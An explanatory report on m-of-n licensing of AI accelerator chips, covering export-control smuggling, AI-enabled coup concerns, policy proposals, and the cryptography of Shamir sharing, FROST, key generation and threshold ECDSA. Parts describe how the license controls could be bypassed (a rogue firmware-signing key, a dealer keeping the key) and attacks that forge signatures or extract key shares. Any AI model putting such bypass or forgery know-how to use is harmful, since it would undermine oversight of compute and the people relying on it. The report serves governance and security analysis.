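# Threshold cryptography and m-of-n authorization for AI chip licenses

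## What an m-of-n license for AI chips is and why it has been proposed

An m-of-n license for AI chips is a proposed way to control the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. A chip built for this system would work only while it held an unexpired license, a signed digital message that permits a stated amount of work. The chip would accept a license only if at least m of n independent keyholders had approved it. The keyholders could be regulators, companies, auditors, courts or governments. Nobody has built such a system, but licensing and shared approval are each used elsewhere. Intel sells licenses that unlock features already present in its processors, and nuclear forces require more than one person to release a weapon.

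The chips are AI accelerators, processors specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100 data-center GPU. They are an attractive point of control because few firms make them and the largest models need many of them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that leading developers have clusters of more than 100,000 H100s, while high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

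### One license, from request to expiry

Suppose there are five keyholders and any three can approve a license. A data-center operator wants an AI chip to keep running next month. The chip produces a license nonce, a fresh random number that it will accept only once, and the operator sends this number to the keyholders along with the chip's identity and the amount of work requested. Each keyholder decides separately. Three approve and sign, and the operator loads the result into the chip. The chip checks that the signatures are genuine, that enough keyholders approved, and that the nonce matches the one it produced. It then adds the new allowance to a counter, which falls as the chip works. If the counter reaches zero before another license arrives, the chip stops or slows to a small fraction of its speed.

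Keyholders can stop a chip without contacting it by declining to sign its next license. The chip needs no network connection, which is why the literature calls this offline licensing. However, nobody can revoke a license once it has been issued. If each license allows a month of work, a chip stolen the day after a renewal can still do about a month of work, so the size of each allowance determines how long a thief can use the chip.

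The approvals depend on digital signatures. Each keyholder has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to make a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. In a sound signature scheme, the public key doesn't help anyone make signatures. The chip stores only public keys, so a thief who takes it apart finds nothing that would help to issue licenses.

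The thief can still try to make the chip skip the check. In the simplest designs, firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip's basic operation, does the checking. Each time the chip starts, secure boot verifies that the chip's maker signed the firmware and refuses to load anything else. But whoever controls the maker's firmware-signing key can issue firmware that ignores the keyholders, so a rule requiring three approvals offers little protection if one company can sign new firmware alone.

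Under an m-of-n quorum, any m of the n keyholders can issue a license, and fewer cannot. The collusion threshold, the smallest number of keyholders who could together issue an improper license, is therefore m. The blocking set, the smallest number whose refusal or absence stops licenses, is n − m + 1, because that leaves only m − 1 keyholders. With three of five, it takes three keyholders to issue an improper license and three to block licenses. With four of five, it takes four to issue an improper license and only two to block. With five of five, a single keyholder can block all licenses. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed set of keyholders, making improper licenses harder to issue also makes licensing easier to block.

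### Smuggled chips and seizures of power

Most of the work on chip licenses grew out of export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but has had trouble enforcing the rules. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but investigators may need years to expose it. Estimates of the total traffic are rough but large. Analysts cited in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, believe that more than a million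 deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets.

An expiring license makes smuggled chips worth much less, although it doesn't stop the shipment. Each chip runs until its allowance is gone, and the issuer has no reason to renew the license. CNAS also expects that owners who must keep renewing can be required to install updates, which would let chipmakers fix security flaws in chips they sold long ago.

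The other worry is that people who hold their chips lawfully could use them to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, any of whom might refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do the work of those people. A head of state, a company's leadership or a faction inside either could then try to take power with very few human accomplices, provided they controlled the AI systems and the computers running them. Requiring a quorum to license the chips would mean that some people could again refuse. If a large cluster runs only while several institutions keep signing its licenses, the plotters have to win over enough of those institutions or bypass the license check in the hardware.

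That also makes the institutions targets. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a plotting group would plausibly try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the most capable AI. An issuer of chip licenses would be such an institution. If three of five keyholders had to sign each license, the plotters would need to compromise three keyholders instead of a single issuer.

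Preventing smuggling and preventing seizures of power call for different license systems, and a design that serves one purpose can undermine the other. A single issuer is enough to counter smuggling and may even be best, because the US government wants to be able to refuse a license on its own authority. If the US and four other countries each held one key under a three-of-five rule, any three of the others could license a chip that the US wanted disabled. But a single issuer is dangerous if the aim is to prevent a seizure of power, because whoever holds the only key can license their own cluster and deny licenses to everyone else's.

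The opponents have different strengths too. A smuggler has the chip in a workshop far from any inspector but probably has no hold over the keyholders. A government determined to keep power may own the data center, and it may be able to send police to keyholders on its territory and order a domestic chipmaker to sign new firmware. Hardware that withstands the smuggler does not help much against such a government if three of the five keyholders are under that government's control.

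Keyholders also need different information in the two cases. To cut off a diverted chip, they need to know who has it or where it is. To judge whether a cluster is helping somebody take over a country, they would need to know something about what the cluster is doing, which its owner may have good reasons to keep private.

### How the proposal developed

In October 2023, while tightening the export rules, the US Commerce Department asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large AI models and suggested that chips with such features could be exempt. Two think-tank reports in 2024 described what a license might look like. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, current firmware and, where the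 rules required one, a current operating license. A single issuer, either the manufacturer or a regulator, would renew the license, with no quorum required. They estimated that leading firms could develop the module in 18 months to four years, and warned that existing commercial security features are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

The RAND Corporation's report described a similar scheme called offline licensing. According to Ansari's (2026) survey of the field, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND's version would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when the license ran out, and RAND compared it to Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells access to features on its processors. Intel On Demand is useful evidence that chipmakers can sell hardware with a remote license attached. It is weaker evidence about security, because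 a government cut off from AI chips has far more at stake than a customer avoiding an Intel feature fee.

The multi-party version appeared in February 2024 in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which kept it separate from licensing for export control. For export control, Sastry and colleagues suggested a license that the regulator would renew and the chip producer would administer. For dangerous training runs, they suggested dividing the "start switch" among several parties, so that chips would begin a large job only after all of them had signed it cryptographically. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires several authorized people to open. They called multi-party control speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it.

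They also gave the main argument against it. Shared control makes it harder for one reckless actor to go ahead alone, but it gives great power to every party with a veto, and they pointed to cases in which well-meant vetoes had blocked desirable projects, including some that the vetoes were supposed to advance. The objection is strongest against the rule they described, in which everyone must sign, because any one keyholder can then block a license. A faction that captured one keyholder could not start its own cluster, but it could stop everyone else's, and it would gain an advantage if it also had chips that needed no license. Lowering m below n removes the single veto, but fewer keyholders then need to collude to issue a license. On privacy, Sastry and colleagues suggested research into zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove a claim about a training run without disclosing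 the details.

Several later versions still required unanimity. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) covers "shared model governance", in which all parties must agree before a model can be trained or run, and lists proofs of concept among the work still to do. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation of frontier AI. According to Ansari, Belfield's version of multi-party control requires all parties to approve a large training run before it begins.

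In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposed licensing AI computation in small increments, so that withholding the next license would turn a model off. A footnote describes a true m-of-n option, in which the system could require signed messages from "N of M different governors", but it gives no values for the two numbers and no signing procedure. By default, the governor would be the company selling the chips. Other researchers have since proposed licenses that all or most of a group of governments must approve.

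Work on licensing has continued, mostly without settling who should sign. O'Gara and colleagues presented licensing as an option if future risks warrant it, or for dealing with less trusted actors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) included offline licensing in a "Compute Pause Button" meant to halt, worldwide, AI training above a set amount of computation. A global pause makes the question of who signs hard to avoid, because rival governments are unlikely to accept a license system whose only key belongs to one of them.

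### Where it stands in 2026

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. It gives multi-party control of training runs the lowest rating, speculative, which is for concepts with no clear path to implementation. Related mechanisms receive somewhat higher ratings.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centers | Currently deployable |
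| License checks built on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| License checks that resist determined attackers | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Multi-party control of training runs | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. This method would miss an unpublished prototype inside a chip company, yet Ansari states without qualification that no prototype exists. Ansari also lists what a design would have to settle: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signer does not respond, who picks the signers, and how much delay the approvals add. Delay looks the easiest to solve for licenses that carry an allowance. If the next month's license arrives before the current one runs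 out, a three-day approval causes no interruption, but it would hold up the work if keyholders had to sign each training run at launch. Choosing the signers is a political problem, and the poor political rating for remote disablement has the same cause. Ansari expects many states to reject an arrangement that puts the power to disable their chips in one place, and notes that proposals to spread that power among several jurisdictions remain conceptual.

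Licensing would also take years to put in place. Ansari combines CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. A program that began in April 2026 would therefore reach wide deployment between late 2031 and spring 2034, and accelerators sold in the meantime would need no license. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described CNAS's operating license as a proposal and reported that no red button for AI exists.

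US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address chip smuggling. According to CSIS, the bill would require "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export. These may include export certificates and periodic checks of a chip's location. A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but it does not stop the chip from working, and neither measure involves a quorum.

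Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors, and argued that such features would be a gift to hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s and which gave US officials a built-in way to read private communications. CNAS also treats Clipper as a design to avoid, but holds that good hardware controls need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. Requiring approval from several keyholders would meet part of Reber's objection, since a hacker who stole one key could not issue licenses, and could not block them if m were well below n. But every chip would still contain a circuit or firmware designed to stop it, and a flaw there could let an attacker shut down chips without any keyholder's signature.

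## Mathematical proof: how a signing key can be split among keyholders

Keyholders can each sign a license and have the chip check that there are at least m signatures. They can also share one signing key, so that any m of them can produce a single signature but no smaller group can. Cryptographers have proved that this second method works under stated assumptions, making it the best-supported part of an m-of-n license. The proofs cover how signatures are made, so they apply even if the chip that checks the signatures is insecure.

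### Splitting a secret into shares

Secret sharing splits a secret number into n shares so that any m shares recover it and fewer than m reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) introduces the problem with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, each group of five must be blocked by a lock that none of them can open. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys.

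Shamir used a polynomial instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general m points determine a polynomial of degree at most m − 1. A dealer chooses a random polynomial of this kind whose value at zero is the secret, then gives keyholder 1 its value at 1, keyholder 2 its value at 2, and so on. Any m keyholders have enough points to find the polynomial and compute its value at zero.

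The arithmetic is modular: after every step, only the remainder on division by a fixed prime number counts. Take 17 as the prime, 5 as the secret, and a rule that any two of three keyholders suffice. The dealer needs a random line through 5 at zero and happens to choose a slope of 3:

f(x) = 5 + 3x

The shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. If keyholders 1 and 3 cooperate, they multiply their shares by the weights 10 and 8 and add the results to get 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192. Since 192 = 11 × 17 + 5, dividing by 17 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the secret.

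The weights come from the formula for a line through two points. Keyholder 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1), or 3/2, and keyholder 3's is 1/(1 − 3), or −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1. So 3/2 becomes 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10, and −1/2 becomes −9, which equals 8 modulo 17. The weights depend only on which keyholders take part, so anyone can calculate them without knowing the secret. Keyholders 1 and 2 would use 2 and 16 instead and would also get 5.

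From one share, keyholder 1 knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 8. If it were 5, the slope would be 3, and if it were 12, the slope would be 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer picked the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. More computing power doesn't help, because the share contains no information about the secret. This depends on the modular arithmetic, since with positive whole numbers a share of 8 would show that the secret was below 8.

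The same argument holds for any m. Shamir also pointed out that a share is no longer than the secret, that the dealer can add keyholders without changing existing shares, and that one keyholder can have several shares. Under a three-share rule for chip licenses, a treaty body with two shares would need only one other keyholder, while any group without the treaty body would need three keyholders.

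Shamir gave the example of a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive carries a share on a magnetic card, and a signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key. Shamir noted that the device stores no secrets between uses. But it briefly holds the whole key during signing, so anyone who had tampered with it could keep a copy and sign alone from then on. For chip licenses, one such copy would be enough to bypass the quorum on every chip that trusts the key.

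### Signing without assembling the key

Some signature schemes let keyholders sign with their shares without ever combining them into a key. The simplest is the Schnorr signature.

The scheme works in a mathematical group, usually the points of an elliptic curve, with an agreed starting point G. A computer can easily multiply G by a number x to get another point, x·G. Finding x from x·G is the discrete logarithm problem, which is believed to be infeasible for ordinary computers at the sizes in use. Points can also be added, and a·G + b·G = (a + b)·G. The private key is a number x, and the public key is the point Y = x·G.

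To sign a message, the signer picks a signing nonce r, a secret random number for one use only, and computes the point R = r·G. A hash function, which scrambles any input into an unpredictable number, turns R, Y and the message into a number c called the challenge. The signer then computes

z = r + c·x

and publishes R and z as the signature. Anyone can recompute c and check that z·G = R + c·Y. The check works because multiplying both sides of the signing equation by G gives exactly that relation between public quantities.

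The signing equation is linear in the key x, because it only multiplies x by a public number and adds another term. Shamir's formula for recovering the key is also linear, because it is a weighted sum of the shares. Each keyholder can therefore apply the signing equation to their own weighted share, and the results add up to what the equation would give for the whole key.

In the small example, suppose keyholders 1 and 3, with shares 8 and 14, choose the nonces 6 and 9, and the challenge is 4. Keyholder 1 computes 6 + 10 × 8 × 4 = 326, which is 3 modulo 17. Keyholder 3 computes 9 + 8 × 14 × 4 = 457, which is 15 modulo 17. The results add up to 18, which is 1 modulo 17. A single signer with the key 5 and the nonce 15 would have computed 15 + 4 × 5 = 35, which is also 1 modulo 17, so the keyholders get the same result without anyone calculating the key. Real systems do the same arithmetic with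 a prime of about 76 digits.

Each nonce hides the weighted share it is added to, so a signer must never use one twice. If the single signer used the nonce 15 again with a challenge of 7, the result would be 50, which leaves a remainder of 16. Anyone could then find the private key by dividing the difference between the two signatures by the difference between the two challenges, which gives (16 − 1)/(7 − 4) = 5.

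### FROST, step by step

The best-documented protocol for threshold Schnorr signatures is FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify it in enough detail for programmers to implement. Their document, RFC 9591, is the consensus of a cryptography research group attached to the body that writes internet standards, though it is not itself a standard. Each signer uses two nonces instead of one:

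| Symbol | What it is | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| xᵢ | Keyholder i's share of the private key | Keyholder i |
| dᵢ, eᵢ | Keyholder i's two signing nonces | Keyholder i, who deletes them after use |
| Dᵢ, Eᵢ | Commitments to the nonces: dᵢ·G and eᵢ·G | Everyone taking part |
| ρᵢ | Binding factor: a hash of the public key, the message, all the commitments and the number i | Everyone taking part |
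| λᵢ | Keyholder i's weight from Shamir's formula | Everyone taking part |
| c | The challenge, as in an ordinary Schnorr signature | Everyone |

A coordinator passes messages between the signers. For a chip license, signing would go as follows.

1. Each keyholder picks dᵢ and eᵢ at random and sends the commitments Dᵢ and Eᵢ to the coordinator. This round does not involve the license, so keyholders can complete it before a request arrives.
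2. The coordinator chooses at least m keyholders and sends each of them the license and the full list of commitments.
3. Each keyholder checks that its own commitments are in the list and that it is willing to sign this license. It then computes everyone's binding factors, adds up all the points Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ to get R, and hashes R, the public key and the license to get c.
4. Each keyholder computes a partial signature, zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + λᵢxᵢc, sends it to the coordinator and deletes its two nonces.
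5. The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get z and publishes R and z.

In the sum, the terms λᵢxᵢ give the private key x, as in Shamir's scheme, and the terms dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ give one combined nonce r. So z = r + c·x, an ordinary Schnorr signature. Standard software for Ed25519, a widely used Schnorr-type scheme, accepts signatures from one version of FROST without modification. The finished signature does not show which keyholders took part or even that there was more than one.

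The second nonce prevents a forgery that worked against earlier threshold Schnorr schemes. Suppose a cheat controls m − 1 shares, one short of a quorum, and asks one honest keyholder to sign many harmless licenses at the same time. In each session the honest keyholder publishes a nonce commitment and later returns a partial signature of the form "nonce plus share times challenge". The sum of these partial signatures has the same form, with the nonces and challenges each summed. It would be a valid partial signature on some other license if that license's challenge equaled the sum of the challenges.

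The cheat can try one commitment after another until the challenges add up to the right number, because each challenge is a hash that depends partly on the cheat's own commitment. With a few hundred sessions open at once, a computer finds a solution quickly. The honest keyholder has then helped to sign a license that it never saw.

FROST blocks this with the binding factor ρᵢ, which depends on the license and on everybody's commitments. The cheat needs the honest nonces to stay fixed while it searches, but any change it makes to the license or the commitments also changes the honest keyholder's combined nonce, dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ.

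The nonces must also be unpredictable. Ordinary Ed25519 software derives its nonce from the key and the message, which removes the need for a random number generator. In FROST, this method would expose an honest signer's key share. A dishonest co-signer could request several signatures on the same license and change its own commitments each time, so that the honest signer's nonces repeated while the challenges differed. Three such signatures give three equations in three unknowns (dᵢ, eᵢ and xᵢ), from which the co-signer could calculate the share xᵢ. Connolly and colleagues therefore have each signer hash 32 fresh random bytes together with its key share. The random bytes keep nonces from repeating, and the share helps protect against a generator whose output an attacker can predict.

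The coordinator needs no secrets. Even if it works with m − 1 corrupt keyholders, it can't forge a signature, though it can prevent the keyholders from completing one. A data-center operator could therefore coordinate the signing of its own licenses.

### Creating the key with no dealer

A dealer who creates the key and hands out the shares knows the whole key. Connolly and colleagues say that a dealer must generate good randomness, keep the secret values confidential and delete them afterwards. Keyholders can't check that the dealer deleted anything. If a government, a chipmaker or one of their employees kept a copy, that party could issue licenses alone, and every signature would look normal.

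Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having every keyholder deal out a small part of the key. In the two-of-three example, keyholder 1 secretly chooses the line 2 + x, keyholder 2 chooses 9 + 4x, and keyholder 3 chooses 11 + 15x. Each sends every other keyholder the value of its line at the recipient's number. Keyholder 1 receives 13 from keyholder 2 and 9 (26 modulo 17) from keyholder 3. It adds 3 from its own line to get 25, which is 8 modulo 17.

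This is the share it had before, because the three lines add up to 22 + 20x, which is 5 + 3x modulo 17. The others get 11 and 14 in the same way. The private key is 5, the sum of the secrets 2, 9 and 11 modulo 17, but each keyholder knows only one of them. Keyholders publish their secrets only in the protected form 2·G, 9·G and 11·G, and anyone can add these points to get the public key, 5·G.

A dishonest keyholder might send inconsistent shares that would let some groups of keyholders sign later but not others. Verifiable secret sharing lets the recipients detect this. In Paul Feldman's practical 1987 version, each keyholder also publishes its slope multiplied by G. For the line 9 + 4x, the public points are 9·G and 4·G, and keyholder 1 can check its share of 13 by confirming that 13·G = 9·G + 4·G. If the equation fails, the keyholder complains before the group adopts the key.

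In a simple key-generation protocol by Torben Pedersen, a dishonest participant can look at the other public contributions before deciding whether its own will count, and so bias the public key toward values it prefers. Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, designed a protocol that prevents this. They also proved that Pedersen's protocol is good enough for threshold Schnorr signatures, so the bias does not let a dishonest participant forge licenses that use those signatures.

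Key generation can also stall if a participant drops out. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys* presents a protocol that always finishes in three rounds of messages if most participants are honest. Five keyholders could then complete the process even if two tried to sabotage it.

### Replacing shares while keeping the key

An attacker who can't break into three keyholders at once may still break into one a year. If the shares never change, the attacker has a quorum after three years. Changing the key would solve this, but it would also require updating every chip, because each one stores the matching public key.

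*Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) shows how to replace the shares without changing the key. The keyholders jointly create a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero. Each keyholder evaluates it at their own number and adds the result to their share. In the example, if this polynomial is 6x, the line 5 + 3x becomes 5 + 9x, and the shares change from 8, 11 and 14 to 14, 6 and 15. The secret is still 5 and the public key is the same, so the chips need no update.

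Shares from different periods don't combine to give the key. An attacker who stole keyholder 1's old share and keyholder 3's new one would compute 10 × 8 + 8 × 15 = 200, which leaves a remainder of 13, not 5. Herzberg and colleagues noted that if a secret must last five years, weekly refreshes cut the time an attacker has to break into enough locations from five years to one week. Every keyholder contributes part of the random polynomial, so nobody knows all of it. Keyholders can also detect a corrupted share and help its owner recover the correct one.

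Their proof requires that fewer than half of the keyholders be corrupt in any one period, and the number who may be corrupt is one less than the quorum. A three-of-five rule meets this condition because two is less than half of five, but a four-of-five rule does not, since three keyholders could be corrupt. An attacker who breaks in during a refresh counts as present in both the period before and the period after.

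Keyholders must also erase their old shares. The refresh does not change the key, so any three shares from the same old period can always recover it. When one keyholder leaves, the others can exclude it from the next refresh, which makes its old share useless on its own. But if three of five governments left a licensing agreement and kept their old shares, they could continue signing valid licenses. The remaining governments would have to create a new key and get it into the chips.

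### Why ECDSA is harder to share

Many existing systems, including some that check firmware, use a different scheme called ECDSA. The two schemes rely on the same kind of elliptic-curve mathematics, but the ECDSA signing equation is

s = k⁻¹ · (h + r·x)

Here x is the private key, k is the signing nonce, h is a number computed from the message, and r comes from the point k·G. The notation k⁻¹ means 1/k in modular arithmetic. Koziel, Gordon and Gentry (2024) call ECDSA "notoriously hard to distribute securely" because this equation is not linear in its secrets.

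One difficulty is that the signers can't invert the nonce by inverting their parts separately and adding the results. For example, if two signers hold the nonce parts 2 and 3, the nonce is 5. Modulo 17, the inverses of 2 and 3 are 9 and 6, which add up to 15, but the inverse of 5 is 7.

The other difficulty is that the equation multiplies the inverted nonce by the key, and nobody holds either secret whole. Multiplying the sum of two signers' nonce parts by the sum of their key parts gives four products. Two of these mix one signer's nonce part with the other signer's key part, so neither signer can calculate them alone.

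Researchers solved both problems with multi-party computation, which lets several people calculate a result from private inputs without showing those inputs to one another. CGGMP, a widely used family of protocols, is named after Ran Canetti, Rosario Gennaro, Steven Goldfeder, Nikolaos Makriyannis and Udi Peled. zkSecurity's *Why threshold ECDSA is trickier than it looks* works through the CGGMP construction for the case where every signer must take part.

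The protocol first swaps the roles of the nonce and its inverse, so that R = k⁻¹·G and s = k·h + r·(k·x). The signers must compute k⁻¹·G without learning k. They jointly pick another random secret, γ, and reveal only the product k·γ and the point γ·G. Dividing γ·G by k·γ gives k⁻¹·G. Since γ is random and unknown to everyone, k·γ reveals nothing about k.

For the mixed products, the signers use multiplicative-to-additive conversion. Suppose Alice's secret is 4 and Bob's is 6. They want two numbers whose difference is the product of their secrets, without either learning the other's secret. Alice encrypts her 4 with Paillier encryption, which lets others do limited arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and sends it to Bob. Without decrypting it, Bob multiplies the hidden number by 6 and adds a random number, say 20. Alice decrypts the result and gets 44. She keeps 44 and Bob keeps 20, and their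 difference is 24, or 4 × 6. In practice Bob's random number is enormous, so Alice can't work out his secret.

Each pair of signers does this conversion twice in each direction, which makes 12 conversions for three signers and 40 for five. Each signer can then compute a part of s, and adding the parts completes the signature.

This protocol needs little more than Shamir's weights to become an m-of-n scheme, and HashCloak, a cryptography company, describes the change as an easy modification. Each member of a quorum multiplies their share by its weight, and the quorum can then run the protocol as though every signer were required. In the earlier example, keyholder 1's share multiplied by its weight is 80, which is 12 modulo 17, and keyholder 3's is 112, which is 10. These add up to 22, which is 5 modulo 17, the key.

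All this assumes that the signers follow the instructions. If they may cheat, the protocol needs many more checks. Suppose Bob's random number is always below 1,000, and Alice enters 1,000 in place of her real secret. If Bob's secret is 6 and his random number is 742, Alice decrypts 1,000 × 6 + 742 = 6,742 and can read off the 6. zkSecurity shows how one dishonest signer could extract another's whole key share this way in a single attempt. CGGMP prevents this attack by requiring a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden number lies within the permitted range. Other proofs show that a signer used the same secret in each step.

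Even a protocol failure can leak information. In another attack that zkSecurity describes, a dishonest signer makes signing fail whenever another signer's nonce is large. The completed signatures then all have small nonces, and this kind of bias can help an attacker find the key.

*UC Non-Interactive, Proactive, Threshold ECDSA with Identifiable Aborts* (Makriyannis, 2020) presents two versions of a threshold ECDSA signing protocol. One signs in four rounds of communication, half as many as the best earlier protocols. The other takes seven rounds but needs less computation to identify cheaters when there are many signers. In both, only the last round needs the message being signed, so keyholders could do the slow part before a license request arrived. Both also include share refresh and work for any threshold, including four-of-five, which the 1995 refresh protocol does not cover.

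A threshold ECDSA signature has the same form as an ordinary one, so a chip that already checks ECDSA would need no new circuit. But the keyholders must run a more complicated protocol than with Schnorr, which leaves more room for mistakes. The security proof also needs more unproven assumptions, including some about Paillier encryption and the difficulty of problems related to factoring large numbers. If a chip's designers can still choose the signature scheme, a Schnorr key is easier to split among keyholders.

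### What the proofs assume

Security proofs for threshold signatures are conditional. The proof for FROST shows that anyone who could forge a signature while controlling the coordinator and at most m − 1 keyholders could also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is infeasible. This holds even if the attacker first persuades the honest keyholders to sign any number of other messages. The proof treats the hash function as perfectly random. No real function is, but cryptographers commonly accept this simplification.

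The limit of m − 1 corrupt keyholders is an assumption about people and institutions that a mathematical proof cannot verify. Five agencies of one government may each hold a share but all obey the same order. Even independent institutions may all store their shares in the same model of device, with the same flaw.

The proof also assumes that the keyholders created and distributed the shares securely, that their random numbers were unpredictable, and that their software does exactly what the protocol specifies. A program can compute the right answer and still leak a share, for example if its running time depends on the secret. Connolly and colleagues advise programmers to use constant-time operations on secret values. Published flaws in threshold-signing software, most of them in ECDSA protocols, show that the assumption about software can fail.

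A large quantum computer would break the discrete logarithm assumption, and with it FROST, ordinary Schnorr signatures and ECDSA. Splitting the key would not help. Fewer than m of Shamir's shares would still reveal nothing about the private key, but an attacker could calculate it from the public key without any shares. This matters for a chip whose public key is fixed in its circuits, because the owner may use the chip for years and nobody can replace the key.

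### What the proofs leave out

None of these results guarantees that a willing quorum will produce a signature. In FROST, every keyholder the coordinator selects must finish. If three of five start to sign and one sends a wrong number or stops responding, the attempt fails, even if the other two were ready to sign. The coordinator can check each partial signature against that keyholder's public information, find the one that sent a bad value, and start again without it. When a keyholder stops responding, the coordinator can't tell whether it refused or lost its connection. A wrapper protocol called ROAST handles both problems by starting new FROST sessions among the keyholders that have responded, until one succeeds.

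A failure can be worse in some ECDSA protocols. Yehuda Lindell's 2017 two-party scheme, which Koziel and colleagues set out to improve, saves time by leaving out some of the proofs during signing. But it requires a "global abort" when a malformed encrypted message appears, so one bad message from a dishonest co-signer can end the use of the key. For licenses, that would let a single hostile keyholder stop every chip that depends on the key.

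Protocols that guarantee completion need a larger share of honest participants. Groth and Shoup (2023), in *Design and analysis of a distributed ECDSA signing service*, guarantee completion even when messages can arrive arbitrarily late, as long as fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt. A group of five could then tolerate one corrupt keyholder, and tolerating two would take seven. Katz and Urban, in *Honest-Majority Threshold ECDSA with Batch Generation of Key-Independent Presignatures*, note that most recent threshold ECDSA protocols are designed to remain secure when a majority is dishonest.

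Raising m makes licenses harder to forge but easier to block, so no protocol can fully protect against both. If m − 1 keyholders are corrupt, the honest ones can always sign only if n is at least 2m − 1. A three-of-five scheme just meets this requirement, but a four-of-five scheme does not.

The proofs also don't cover whether a license should have been issued. They define a forgery as a signature on a message that the honest keyholders did not agree to sign. If a smuggler deceives three keyholders with false paperwork, or a government threatens them, the license they sign is valid and the proofs still hold. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message, so that they don't become "signing oracles" that sign whatever they receive. The checks depend on the application. For a chip license, they would include at least the chip's identity, the size of the allowance and who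 is asking.

Keyholders can do this only if they see the license itself. FROST signs the full message, but an application may shorten a long message to a hash first, and a keyholder can't tell from the hash whether the license covers a legitimate data center or a thousand smuggled chips. A careful keyholder would ask for the complete license and compute the hash on its own equipment before signing.

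## Three ways a chip can check that enough keyholders agreed

Suppose again that any three of five keyholders can license a chip. With a multisignature, each of the three signs the license separately and the chip counts the signatures. With a threshold signature, they use their shares of a single key to make one signature, through a protocol such as FROST, and send it to the chip. With a reconstructed key, they load their shares into one device that rebuilds the key and signs, as in Shamir's check-signing example.

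An honest quorum can get a chip running with any of the three, but the methods differ in how much the chip can check for itself and how much a thief has to steal.

### Multisignature: the chip does the counting

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode for counting signatures. Its proposal, called FlexHEG, would attach a guarantee processor to each AI chip, a separate, auditable processor that monitors the chip's work and enforces rules on it. The rules would need updating over time, and the processor would accept an update only if k of n named parties had signed it, where k means the same as m.

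The procedure starts with the update file, a list of signatures labeled by signer, a stored list of authorized signers with their public keys, and the number k. It then works like this:

1. Compute a hash of the update file.
2. Take the next signature. If its label is not on the list of authorized signers, skip it.
3. If that signer already counts toward the total, skip the signature.
4. Check the signature against the hash, using the signer's stored public key. If it is valid, add the signer to the total.
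5. If the total has reached k, accept the update. Otherwise go back to step 2, and reject the update when no signatures are left.

The same loop would work for licenses if the keyholders signed the license, including its nonce and allowance, instead of an update. Suppose k is three and a smuggler submits two signatures from keyholder A, one from a stranger and one from keyholder B. The loop counts A's first signature, skips A's second and the stranger's, counts B's, and rejects the license because the total is only two.

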